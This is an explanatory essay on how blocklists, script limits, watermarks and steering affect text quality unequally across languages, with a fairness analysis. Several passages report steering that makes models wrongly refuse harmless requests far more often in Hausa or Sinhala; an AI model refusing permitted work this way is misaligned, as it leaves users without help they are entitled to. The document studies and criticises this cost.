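English blocklists have a milder form of the last problem. "Stupid" usually has different tokens with a capital letter or a space in front, and a model can also write it in pieces. *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for generating database queries, notes that masks apply to token numbers rather than spellings, and that several token numbers can have the same spelling. The number of possible token sequences also grows with a word's length. A string of n bytes can be divided in at most 2^(n−1) ways, which is 32 for a six-letter English word and 131,072 for six Devanagari characters (18 bytes). Most of those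 pieces aren't in any vocabulary, so the real numbers are far smaller, but a complete list would still tend to be longer for Hindi.

A better blocklist tracks the bytes written so far, regardless of token boundaries, and forbids any token that would complete a banned word. This catches every spelling and leaves other words alone, but it brings back the soccer problem. Suppose that in another language the word for "stupid" has two tokens, and the model gives the second a probability of 99% after the first. Banning "stupid" in English moves its 7% probability to other complete words. In the other language, the model still writes the first token 7% of the time and then has to choose from the remaining 1%, which may not produce a word at all. The KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats, but one sentence in 14 could contain a broken word. A system that can go back and choose again would avoid this.

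That example assumes a model that uses banned words unusually often. If a model would use a banned word in one answer out of 1,000, blocking only complete banned words can change at most about one answer in 1,000, in any language. Banning a token that other words share could change nearly every answer. Any large difference between languages is therefore more likely to come from blocklists that ban shared tokens than from those that block only complete words.

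The script alone doesn't determine the risk. Firestone and colleagues also show two Serbian Cyrillic words in which the Qwen3 tokenizer keeps every letter whole. Frequent Chinese characters are usually single tokens, but many of those in old Korean documents take two or three, according to *Leveraging External Knowledge for Historical Document Restoration via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). Modern Korean is in between. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), 22.4% of four-syllable expressions needed more than four tokens with Qwen3-14B, so at least one syllable in each of those expressions was split.

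The effect of a ban also depends on the tokenizer. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 allow tokens that contain parts of letters. Gemma and Mistral split a character into single bytes only if it is missing from the vocabulary. In Gemma, banning a Hindi word would therefore rarely involve fragments of letters, though the word could still share tokens with harmless words.

Constrained decoding software can also fail outright. Firestone and colleagues found that two tools, Synchromesh and SynCode, had trouble with rules that included characters outside the basic English set, because the tools checked characters instead of bytes. In a test that asked for a single emoji, the old version of SynCode crashed on all 100 examples. After the developers switched it to bytes, it never crashed, and 62% of its answers were correct. The same weakness could affect rules written in Hindi, or in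 French with accents, but the test covered only emoji.

Filters that read text as a model generates it have a related problem. If a program converts the first five tokens of the Rigveda example to text separately from the other seven, the letter न is lost because its bytes are split between the two groups. A filter would then miss a banned word containing that letter.

### A script limit in a small Korean model

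*CHERRY* (Kwon and Park, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of a script rule. Its 1.8-billion-parameter Korean model took most of its vocabulary from the cl100k family, including 2,015 tokens written entirely in foreign scripts such as Chinese or Cyrillic. To keep these out of Korean answers, Kwon and Park labelled every token by script and gave the system a list of permitted scripts for each request. Digits, spaces, code symbols and tokens of no clear script are always allowed.

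Even with the rule off, the model wrote no Chinese characters in the two tests designed to provoke them, so those tests couldn't show whether the rule works. Kwon and Park therefore reversed the rule and allowed only Latin script in the answer to a Korean prompt. In 128 tokens, the number of Hangul characters (Korean letters) fell from 46 to 9. The remaining characters came from byte fragments, which the system always allows.

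This is an example of the blocklist dilemma in a real model. Allowing the fragments let a fifth of the Korean characters through, but banning them would also have blocked other rare characters and symbols that depend on them. A rule allowing only Korean would not let English words through in this way, because every basic English letter is a single byte and any token made of these letters is easy to label.

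The experiment did not measure quality, since nobody rated the text. It also tested the reversed rule on only one prompt. In a separate check, a Korean-only rule left a block of Python code intact, but this shows only that the exemption for code works.

Script is also an imprecise proxy for language. A Latin-only rule permits Turkish and Vietnamese as well as English, and a Devanagari rule treats Hindi and Nepali alike. Kwon and Park acknowledge that such rules don't stop foreign content written in the permitted script. For example, a Hindi insult in Latin letters would pass a Latin-only rule.

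### Hard and soft language limits

The closest thing to a proper comparison across languages comes from systems that look up documents before answering. When the documents are in a different language from the intended answer, the model often drifts into the wrong language, usually English. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Xu and Xie, 2025) tests two decoding rules against this drift. The hard rule allows only tokens of the intended language. The soft rule starts after the first few tokens and multiplies the logits of the intended language's tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages' tokens by 0.9.

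They gave Llama 3 8B questions in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, with documents in a different language. The table shows averages over three document languages. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference answer, and length is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning.

| Answer language | ROUGE, instruction only | ROUGE, hard limit | ROUGE, soft limit | Length, instruction only | Length, hard limit |
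|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.201 | 0.171 | 0.294 | 95 | 41 |
| Arabic | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.330 | 83 | 53 |
| Russian | 0.336 | 0.341 | 0.405 | 88 | 57 |

The hard limit lowered the Chinese score by 15% and hardly changed the Arabic and Russian scores. The paper says that hard limits often do worse than a simple instruction, but in these figures that is true only of Chinese. The limit shortened reasoning by 57% in Chinese and by a little over a third in the other two languages.

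The damage in Chinese may be worse than 15%. With the instruction alone, only 68% to 80% of the Chinese answers were in Chinese, compared with 85% to 89% for Arabic and 80% to 87% for Russian. Answers in the wrong language get low ROUGE scores, so enforcing the language could have raised scores most in Chinese, yet they fell. Li and colleagues suggest that strict filtering removes useful foreign-language cues, but this doesn't explain why the damage was limited to Chinese. ROUGE scores may also respond differently in Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

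The soft limit raised the score in every language, and most in Chinese. However, multiplying a favoured token's logit by 1.1 makes the token less likely if the logit is negative. For example, a Chinese token's logit of −2 would fall to −2.2. Adding the same number to every logit normally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but under this rule it would change them, so the rule could be stronger in one model than another for no good reason. Adding a constant to the favoured logits would be safer.

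In these results, one hard constraint lowered quality by different amounts in different languages, with the same model and questions. But the constraint was not a safety measure, and the comparison did not include English answers.

### Required formats and citations

Experiments with JSON, a common machine-readable format, have had mixed results on whether enforcing it lowers quality. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of enforcing JSON separately from that of asking for it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement lowered the accuracy of Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0% but raised a weaker model's from 0% to 75%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found changes of only −0.7 to +3.3 points in three models from Google and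 OpenAI. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, constrained output was at least as good as unconstrained output when the prompt and format matched.

The large losses may occur because a strict rule prevents the model from working through the problem in prose before it writes the JSON. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover this case. Whatever the cause, the losses vary so much between models that a comparison of languages would have to use the same model for all of them.

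None of these results compares languages, and the multilingual tests of structured output measure other things. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) extends a test of software function calling to Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Hindi. It keeps function names in English and translates only what the user would supply, so a correct answer often mixes two languages and sometimes two scripts. A rule that allowed only one script would block the mixed-script answers. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) comes nearer because its design compares a model's built-in function calling with JSON requested in the prompt, in both Arabic and English. But the model was trained to do built-in function calling, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of a decoding rule. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) calls earlier multilingual work in this area limited in scope and experimental control.

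*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models cite the correct document when it is in English or one of eight other languages. Each model received an English question, several documents and a sentence that one of the documents supports, and had to cite that document by number. The other documents were all in English. Every model was most accurate when the supporting document was in English, including when the system allowed only valid document numbers.

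The forced format did not consistently widen or narrow the gap. The difference between English and Swahili documents grew from 14.4 to 25.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B but shrank from 12.2 to 8.3 for Gemma 3 27B. These changes can't be attributed to the constraint, because something else also differed between the two experiments. If the correct number was already the model's first choice, banning other tokens leaves it in first place, so accuracy should never fall. Yet the English score of Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 85.9% to 51.0%. Every output was also a single digit, so the results concern the language a model reads. They provide little evidence about how constraining the language it writes affects quality.

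No published study appears to have measured the quality cost of a safety constraint, such as a blocklist, separately for each language. Bans could plausibly do more damage in languages whose words break into tokens that also appear in other words, but this is untested. A researcher could study part of the question without generating any text, by running equivalent lists of banned words in English, Hindi and Korean through a tokenizer and counting how many harmless words in ordinary text contain a banned token.

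## Adjusting interventions to the language

If a fixed setting does more damage in some languages than in others, developers could vary it. They could weaken an intervention where few next tokens are plausible, or give each language its own strength, detection threshold or steering direction. Several watermarks that vary their strength from token to token do less damage than a fixed bias, but there is little evidence that they also narrow the gap between languages.

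### Leaving predictable tokens alone

*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced an early design of this type, called SWEET, for computer code. At each step, SWEET calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities and adds the usual bias to the green tokens only when the entropy is above a threshold.

The sentence in the earlier example has 30 open choices among 16 words and 30 word endings that the model predicts with 99% certainty. A green-list watermark with a bias of 2 raises the average number of wrong endings from 0.30 to 1.06. An ending with only one alternative has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and an open choice has 4 bits. With a threshold between these values, SWEET would not watermark the endings, so the average would stay at 0.30.

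Skipping the endings would also make the watermark easier to detect. Detectors usually calculate a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. For this sentence, the average z-score would be 3.2 with all 60 tokens counted and 4.2 with only the 30 open choices counted, because the endings add more noise than evidence.

The drawback is that SWEET's detector must calculate the same entropies, so it needs the model as well as the text and the key. Outside organisations could not check for the watermark without access to the model's probabilities.

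Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, avoid this problem by using the total probability of the green tokens, g, instead of entropy. Their watermark raises it to

g′ = g + r(1 − g),

where r is the strength. When g is below a threshold, r is close to zero. Above the threshold, r increases with g. The detector simply counts green tokens, so it doesn't need the model.

This rule exists because when green tokens have little probability, a strong push promotes words the model had given low probability. Wang and colleagues measure quality by how similar the probabilities are before and after watermarking, and effectiveness by how much probability moves from red to green tokens. They prove that the best r for any weighted sum of the two rises with g. For example, if effectiveness has a weight of 0.1, the best r is 0.13 when g is 10%, 0.37 when it is 50% and 0.47 when it is 90%.

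MorphMark would also protect the word endings. If the correct ending is red, g is only 1%, so a threshold above that would leave the probabilities almost unchanged. If the correct ending is green, the watermark makes it even more likely. In tests on English web text with the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 10.5 without a watermark, 11.5 with an ordinary green list and 11.2 with MorphMark. MorphMark avoided about a quarter of the increase. Detectors caught at least 99% of the watermarked texts with either method.

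### Measuring how much choice grammar allows

Entropy and green probability both depend on the model. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, use grammar instead. Their watermark, STELA, works as follows:

1. Software called a tagger labels every word or word part in a large collection of human writing with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.
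2. For each short sequence of labels, the researchers count which labels come next.
3. They calculate the entropy of the next label and divide it by the highest value possible for the number of labels observed. The result, λ, is 0 when the next label is certain and 1 when all the observed labels are equally likely.
4. During generation, the system tags the text so far, looks up λ and multiplies the green-list bias by it.

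The detector tags the finished text and gives more weight to tokens where λ is high. In symbols,

λ = H / log₂ K,

where H is the entropy in bits and K is the number of different labels that followed the sequence.

The same four researchers later used this measure in LUNA, a distortion-free watermark, and illustrated it with English and Korean. After an article and an adjective, as in "a quiet …", the next English word is almost always a noun. After a Korean noun and the particle that marks it as an object, the next word can be a verb, an adverb or the start of a phrase describing another noun. If the English options have probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1%, and the Korean ones 50%, 30% and 20%, then λ is 0.17 for English and 0.94 for Korean. The watermark therefore acts weakly at the English position and strongly at the Korean one.

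The example also shows a weakness of the method. The word after "a quiet" is almost certainly a noun, but it could be "street", "evening", "child" or hundreds of others. A watermark could favor some of them without harming the text, yet λ is low. Across 500 English texts, the correlation between average λ and the model's average entropy was only 0.351, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

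λ also doesn't directly protect the endings of split words, because it measures how open the grammar is rather than whether "hospi" has only one sensible continuation. For languages with many tokens per word, SWEET and MorphMark address the likely source of damage more directly.

STELA varies the watermark's strength by position within a language, but its average strength is no lower in languages with less grammatical freedom. The average λ was 0.575 for English, 0.523 for Chinese and 0.475 for Korean. Park and colleagues divided 2 by these averages to keep the average bias at 2 in each language, which gives a maximum bias of 3.5 in English, 3.8 in Chinese and 4.2 in Korean.

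These averages also depend on how finely linguists divide the parts of speech. With one simpler set of labels for all three languages, the average was 0.686 for English and 0.647 for Korean, so the gap shrank from 0.100 to 0.039. Much of the apparent difference in grammatical freedom may therefore come from the labels.

Park and colleagues compared STELA with other watermarks on three small models, each writing in all three languages. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

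| Model and language | Green list | SWEET | MorphMark | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, English | 95.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2, Chinese | 96.2 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2, Korean | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3, English | 95.8 | 96.8 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3, Chinese | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3, Korean | 90.2 | 91.4 | 77.8 | 95.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X, English | 97.8 | 96.2 | 91.0 | 98.8 |
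| HyperCLOVA X, Chinese | 92.8 | 85.0 | 75.6 | 93.2 |
| HyperCLOVA X, Korean | 94.8 | 91.6 | 76.6 | 96.0 |

Compared with the ordinary green list, STELA improved detection most in Korean on every model, and MorphMark weakened it most in Korean. MorphMark's more cautious rule can therefore protect text but make detection much weaker in one language. SWEET did worse than the ordinary green list in most rows, so its advantage in the worked example doesn't always appear in real prose. The comparison between languages is rough because the English texts were stories, the Chinese texts were news and the Korean texts were general web text.

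STELA improved detection but did not clearly improve quality. Its perplexity was similar to that of the other methods. When GPT-5.1 compared English texts, it preferred STELA to the ordinary green list 52.1% of the time, which is too close to half to show a difference. However, STELA detected Korean texts better than the ordinary green list did on all three models, so a provider could lower the bias in Korean until detection fell to the green list's level.

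### LUNA's results in six languages

LUNA uses λ to set the number of rounds in SynthID-Text's tournament. The quarter of positions with the lowest λ in a language get 5 rounds, the middle half get 15, and the top quarter get 30. Because the cut-offs are percentiles within each language, every language gets about the same average number of rounds. Like STELA, LUNA is designed to adjust to grammar within each language and keep average strength equal between languages.

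Park and colleagues tested LUNA on Wikipedia and news text in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic, with 500 prompts for each of the 12 combinations. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked text gets a higher detection score than a random unwatermarked one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For quality, they measured how much the median perplexity changed in either direction. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations.

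| Watermark | AUROC | Shift in median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LUNA | 0.9959 | 0.045 |
| MorphMark | 0.9902 | 0.425 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.9972 | 0.463 |
| SWEET | 0.9985 | 0.915 |
| STELA | 0.9982 | 1.182 |
| Green list | 0.9982 | 1.290 |

LUNA achieved an AUROC above 0.99 and a perplexity shift below 0.1 in 9 of the 12 settings. No other published method did so in more than two.

The figure of 0.045 is optimistic. LUNA can use different numbers of preceding labels, and for each setting the researchers chose the number that gave the smallest perplexity shift on the same texts they then reported. With one fixed number for all settings, the average shift was between 0.100 and 0.138, still less than a third of MorphMark's.

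Chance could account for much of what remains. If the perplexity of individual texts had a standard deviation of 2, the medians of two unwatermarked sets of 500 would differ by about 0.13 on average. LUNA's effect on perplexity may therefore be too small for this experiment to measure. If so, that is good for users, but the experiment can't show which language lost the most quality.

The comparison with SynthID-Text also favours LUNA. Park and colleagues gave both methods the same expected number of tournament candidates. Because this number doubles with every round, SynthID-Text used about 28 rounds at almost every token, while LUNA averaged about 16. Some of LUNA's advantage may therefore come from using fewer rounds. Comparing LUNA with a version of SynthID-Text that always uses 16 rounds would show how much.

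There is little evidence that grammar works better than the model's own entropy. Park and colleagues built a version of SynthID-Text that sets the number of rounds by entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.9960 and a perplexity shift of 0.079. That shift is larger than LUNA's selected figure but smaller than any of its fixed ones. The main advantage of grammar is that the detector doesn't need the model.

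The next table shows LUNA's average rank among nine methods in each language, where 1 is best, across Wikipedia and news. The cut-offs are the values of λ that separate 5 rounds from 15 and 15 from 30.

| Language | Model | λ cut-offs | Detection rank | Perplexity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.558, 0.696 | 3 | 1 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.553, 0.663 | 6 | 1 |
| Korean | EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 0.374, 0.618 | 8 | 1 |
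| Japanese | Sarashina 2.2 3B | 0.522, 0.640 | 8 | 1 |
| German | EuroLLM 1.7B | 0.520, 0.748 | 6 | 1 |
| Arabic | Jais 1.3B | 0.454, 0.519 | 7 | 1 |

LUNA changed perplexity least in every language, and its detection rank was best in English. The ranks exaggerate differences in detection, because six of the nine methods had an average AUROC above 0.995. The Arabic cut-offs are so close together that small errors in estimating λ could change the number of rounds, yet LUNA met both targets in Arabic on Wikipedia and news. This also suggests that its success may not depend much on measuring grammar precisely.

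Each language had a different model, so the results cannot show whether LUNA affects languages equally. A difference between Korean and Arabic might come from their models, EXAONE and Jais, rather than from LUNA. LUNA also needs a tagger for every language. Taggers tend to be least accurate in languages with little annotated text, and messages that mix languages could cause tagging errors. Park and colleagues leave low-resource languages to future work.

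### Adjusting strength to the number of tokens

Nemecek and colleagues propose making green lists depend on fertility, so that a language with more tokens per sentence does not receive proportionally more interventions. They did not test this. A simple version would lower the bias in high-fertility languages until the total shift per sentence matched that in English.

How much this helps depends on how the uncertainty is spread across tokens. If the 120-bit sentence consists of 60 equal choices among four options, lowering the bias from 2 to 1.43 would reduce its total shift from 16.8 nats to 9.8, the same as for the 30-token English version.

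For the sentence with 30 open choices and 30 nearly certain endings, a bias of 1.85 would be enough, because its total shift was only 11.1 nats. But the average number of wrong endings would fall only from 1.06 to 0.93. Fertility reflects how many endings there are but not how predictable they are, so a correction based on it can leave most of the wrong endings in place.

Another option is to watermark only tokens that begin a word. A detector could often identify these tokens from the tokenizer alone. However, this would be difficult in Chinese and Japanese, which do not mark word boundaries with spaces. In Turkish, it would also exclude endings where the writer has a real choice, for example between tenses.

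A tokenizer that splits words more evenly across languages would reduce the difference at its source. If each word in the example were a single token, there would be no separate endings to get wrong. But developers choose the tokenizer before training, so changing it usually means retraining the model, and a larger vocabulary makes the model bigger. A more even tokenizer might not remove the inequality either, since a larger model with the same tokenizer preserved quality better in the audit.

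### Detection thresholds for each language

A provider can change the detection threshold without changing the text. Typical scores for unwatermarked text can differ between languages, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate overall may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. With XSIR on the base version of Qwen, setting the threshold separately for each language raised average detection from 21.5% to 79.4%.

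The gains were much smaller for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what most people use. In 14 of 18 combinations of watermark and model, separate thresholds changed average detection by less than 5 percentage points. For the ordinary green list on Gemma, detection rose only from 38.9% to 41.1%. Nemecek and colleagues call the poor detection in these models mostly a calibration problem, but calibrating by language seems to solve little of it.

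Text in the wrong language can also distort a threshold. With Unigram on the base version of Gemma, the shared threshold was so high that the detector caught nothing. Separate thresholds raised average detection to 79.9%. Keeping one threshold but excluding outputs in the wrong language raised it to 98.7%. A provider should therefore check for such outputs before calibrating.

None of this improves the text, because the detector runs after the model has written it. Better detection could help indirectly by letting the provider use a weaker watermark. Separate thresholds also require the detector to identify the language, which can be hard for short or mixed-language messages.

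### Steering directions and caps for each language

A steering direction calculated in the target language should cause less unwanted movement than an English one. In the study by Yoo and colleagues, steering along the English axis would cause 2.4 units of sideways movement for each unit of movement along the Swahili assistant axis. Steering along a second, independently calculated Swahili axis would cause only about 0.5. This approach requires a set of role-playing answers in every language, and the direction will be less reliable if the model or the translations are poor.

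Activation capping could also use a separate cap for each language. Setting each cap at the 25th percentile of ordinary answers in that language would change about a quarter of ordinary answers in every language. This would avoid treating the model's normal state in most languages as abnormal, but it would also mean assuming that state is safe. If a model is more willing to help with dangerous requests in Burmese than in English, a cap based on its usual Burmese behaviour might leave that difference in place.

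Examples in the target language do not guarantee equal results across languages. Aziz and colleagues used 64 examples in each target language for their gated steering method, but wrongful refusals on Qwen still rose far more in Sinhala than in Swahili. A provider would have to measure both harmful answers and wrongful refusals in each language before choosing an intervention strength.

### Equal quality cost or equal detection

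Lowering a watermark's bias in one language reduces the loss of quality there, but it also makes the watermark harder to detect. When green tokens start with half the probability, reducing the bias from 2 to 1 cuts the KL divergence by two-thirds, from 0.328 to 0.111 nats. The evidence that each token gives an ideal detector falls by the same amount.

The table applies this to the 60-token sentence with 30 nearly certain endings. The last column shows how many such sentences a detector needs for an average z-score of 4. For the 30-token English version, which has no split words, the detector needs 0.9 sentences at a bias of 2.

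| Watermark | Wrong endings per sentence | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 2 | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| Bias of 1.85, for the same total shift as in English | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| Bias of 1 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| Bias of 2, skipping nearly certain tokens | 0.30 | 0.9 |

Halving the bias removes about four-fifths of the extra wrong endings, but the detector needs almost three times as much text. That might be acceptable for a news article, but many chatbot answers would be too short. Skipping the predictable tokens avoids this trade-off in the example, provided the detector can identify them.

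Such an easy solution may not exist for real languages. *TripPattern* (2026) tests a watermark that divides the vocabulary into two alternating groups and a neutral one, with the same settings in four languages. It acknowledges that the best settings may differ between languages, and reports that detection can get worse where the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens. If a language has fewer open choices for the same content, a watermark that uses only those choices will need longer texts to be detected. A provider that wants equal detection in short texts would have to bias the remaining choices more strongly.

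In the rephrasing experiment in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, text with strongly detectable watermarks lost more meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. If the difference is real, weakening the watermark enough to equalise quality would also weaken detection in those three languages at the same text length.

A watermark that barely lowers quality would make the conflict less important. Sander and colleagues used the same TextSeal settings in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, and found no significant increase in refusals or in answers in the wrong script. They applied the watermark to the model's reasoning, so the test is weaker evidence about a watermark in the answer itself. Their prompts also asked for only 50 to 150 words, and at that length, weakening a watermark in one language could make it much harder to detect.

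## When an unequal quality cost is unfair

A watermark that costs Hindi text 5 points of quality and English text 2 treats the two languages unequally. Calling it unfair takes a further argument, which rests on four premises:

1. The loss falls on people because of their language.
2. It is large enough to matter to them.
3. The provider could reduce it at acceptable expense.
4. The same people get no benefit that makes up for it.

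The argument also assumes that a loss meeting all four conditions is unfair. This assumption is fairly easy to accept, so most of the disagreement is about whether real interventions meet the conditions.

### Does the loss depend on people's language?

A rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it, as a minimum height for a job excludes more women than men. The four-fifths rule for hiring tests for this by comparing results between groups, regardless of the employer's intentions. A provider that applies the same green-list watermark to every language could likewise disadvantage speakers of some of them. The watermark adds the same bias to every green token, but the tokenizer and the training data can make its effect on quality differ between languages.

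Many people who speak Hindi or Arabic can't write to a chatbot in English, although a provider could also point out that many can. People who know English may still need text in another language, such as a letter to a Turkish landlord.

A more serious difficulty is that the worst-affected language changes from one model and watermark to the next. In the audit, the ordinary green list greatly changed Arabic text on one model and barely changed it on another, which looks more like bad luck than a disadvantage of speaking Arabic. But the second model's better result doesn't help someone who uses only the first. The evidence can support the claim that a particular product is worse for its Arabic users, but not that watermarking in general is worse for Arabic speakers. Nemecek and colleagues make only the narrower claim, calling a language underserved if it has the worst measured result for one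 combination of watermark, model and type of prompt.

### Is the loss large enough to matter?

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, and internal tests found that the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), citing a Euractiv article, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, has said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts.

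If that is true in every language, these watermarks' effect on quality poses no fairness problem, because any difference between languages would also be almost nothing. But Anthropic's article gives no results by language, and its main outside evidence is the Gemini test, which pooled users of all languages. The second premise is therefore undecided for the watermarks now in use. It is much easier to defend for some kinds of steering. In one experiment, a steering method made a model refuse half of all harmless requests in Hausa but few in Igala, which clearly makes a difference to Hausa speakers.

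Equal losses in quality can do unequal harm, because the effect of a loss also depends on how good the text was before. Suppose people can use a text as it is if its quality score is at least 68, and otherwise have to rewrite it. A 5-point loss that takes English from 90 to 85 makes no difference to users, but one that takes Hindi from 70 to 65 means they have to rewrite the text. The loss could also matter less in Hindi, since people who already correct every Hindi answer may hardly notice a few more mistakes. Only users of each language can show which is true, by reporting whether they had to change the text.

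### Could the provider reduce it at acceptable expense?

Testing has to come first, and it takes about as much work for a language with a hundred thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in readers' preferences takes about 4,800 pairs of texts per language, or 160 hours of reading at two minutes per pair. For the EU's 24 official languages, that is 3,840 hours, or about two years' work for one person. A company the size of Google could easily afford this, but a small start-up might not be able to. The start-up may not have to do it alone, because the EU's code lets a company that builds on someone else's model rely on the model developer's tests of its marking.

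The drawbacks of a remedy vary more. Leaving nearly certain tokens unmarked can protect word endings without weakening detection, at least in the simplest calculations, so a provider would need a good reason not to try it. But lowering the watermark's strength in Hindi would give Hindi readers less protection.

The company that sells a product may not control the cause of the problem. Nemecek and colleagues make the companies that deploy a model responsible for setting detection thresholds for each language, watermark designers for changing green lists, and model developers for making vocabularies more balanced. A company that rents a model can't replace its tokenizer, but it can choose another model or watermark, or warn users that the output is worse in their language. It therefore still has some responsibility, though less than the developer.

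### Who gains and who pays

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, because a watermark mainly protects readers, who might otherwise mistake machine text for human writing, while the loss of quality first affects the person who asked for the text. Mistakes in the text affect readers too, but that person has to correct them or send out something worse.

Most people are both writers and readers. A Hindi speaker whose watermarked letter is slightly worse may also benefit when a newspaper exposes a machine-written Hindi news site, and that gain might make up for the loss. The gain depends on whether anyone checks texts for watermarks. The European Commission's final code lets providers restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until detection becomes more reliable. Ordinary readers may therefore have no direct way to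 check a suspicious text. Readers of a language with few fact-checkers would then gain less than English readers, even if the detector worked equally well in both languages.

Being identifiable can also be a disadvantage for some writers, even if the quality of their text doesn't suffer. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped its plans for a watermark after a survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use it less with one. Better detection in a language can therefore be unwelcome to people who write in it, even though it helps readers. Those writers will gain little by switching services, since Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all joined Anthropic in signing the part of the EU's code that covers marking.

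Watermarking may most disadvantage people who write in a second language. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office's own press release could carry an AI signal even if the office used Claude only to clean it up or translate it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave few traces because most of the words are still the writer's, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. So someone who drafts a report in Turkish and has Claude translate it into English will hand in a watermarked report, while a native speaker who writes the same report in English and has Claude check the spelling probably will not.

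*Who Gets Flagged?* describes a similar pattern in work by Xie on student essays. Native and non-native speakers of English followed the same rules about permitted AI help, but the AI changed more of the non-native speakers' text, so their essays carried a stronger watermark and detectors flagged them more often. The detectors correctly identified AI involvement, but it is unfair for a teacher to treat that as proof of cheating. Anthropic warns that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. All the essays were in English, so comparing watermarks in English and Turkish output would not reveal this problem.

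Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to the EU. If the watermark did reduce quality in Yoruba, a user in Nigeria would get worse text because of a European law made mainly to protect people in Europe.

When steering makes a model refuse a harmless question in Sinhala, the person who asked bears the whole cost. Refusing dangerous requests benefits possible victims, who may live anywhere and speak any language. Steering away from abuse is closer to an exchange, because the user who gets slightly duller text also avoids the insult.

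### Four standards for three languages

Even people who accept all four premises can disagree about what a fair result would be. In the invented example below, each cell gives text quality from 0 to 100, with the share of machine texts that a detector catches in brackets. A stronger watermark helps the detector catch more texts but lowers quality, most of all in Yoruba.

| Policy | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
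|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 90 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 50 (0%) |
| Same setting everywhere | 88 (98%) | 65 (88%) | 44 (75%) |
| Equal loss | 88 (98%) | 68 (60%) | 48 (45%) |
| Equal final quality | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (0%) |
| Best quality for the worst-off language | 88 (98%) | 65 (88%) | 50 (0%) |
| Equal ratio of benefit to cost | 85 (100%) | 66 (80%) | 47 (60%) |

Using the same setting for every language is equal treatment in a formal sense, but the quality losses are 2, 5 and 6 points. The equal-loss policy brings every loss to 2 points, with much weaker detection for Hindi and Yoruba readers. A 5-point loss in every language would also meet the equal-loss standard, although English would lose 3 more points than before and gain almost nothing. Equal loss can't be all that fairness requires, because it doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes.

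Requiring equal final quality means blaming the watermark for a gap that existed before anyone switched it on. No watermark setting can raise Yoruba above 50, so the only way to make the three languages equal is to make English and Hindi worse. Compared with the policy in the next row, English loses 38 points and Hindi loses 15, while Yoruba speakers are no better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Derek Parfit, who named it, suggested giving priority to people who are worse off instead of making everyone equal. A provider may well have a duty to close the gap between English and Yoruba, but it should do so by improving the model's Yoruba.

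Choosing the best outcome for the worst-off language avoids levelling down. John Rawls defended a similar rule for the basic institutions of a society, though not for individual products. If only quality counts, this rule means switching the watermark off in Yoruba, which leaves Yoruba readers without any protection. If protection counts too, the best setting depends on how much it is worth. Suppose that catching another 10% of machine texts is worth as much to Yoruba speakers as w points of quality. Of the four Yoruba settings in the table, switching the watermark off is best if w is below 0.44. The setting that loses 2 points is best if w is between 0.44 and 0.67, the one that loses 3 is best between 0.67 and 2, and the original setting is best above 2. Yoruba speakers should be asked how much w is, and an engineer who equalises quality scores has in effect chosen it for them.

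The last policy gives every language 20 percentage points of detection per point of quality lost. In the example, English already had a much better ratio, 49 to 1, which no available setting can match in Hindi or Yoruba. To equalize the ratios, the provider has to strengthen the English watermark, which lowers quality by 3 more points and raises detection by only 2. This is levelling down again, because the provider could keep the new Hindi and Yoruba settings and leave English alone. The ratio also doesn't show how much people gain or lose. A watermark that caught 2% of texts and lowered quality by a tenth of a point would have the same ratio.

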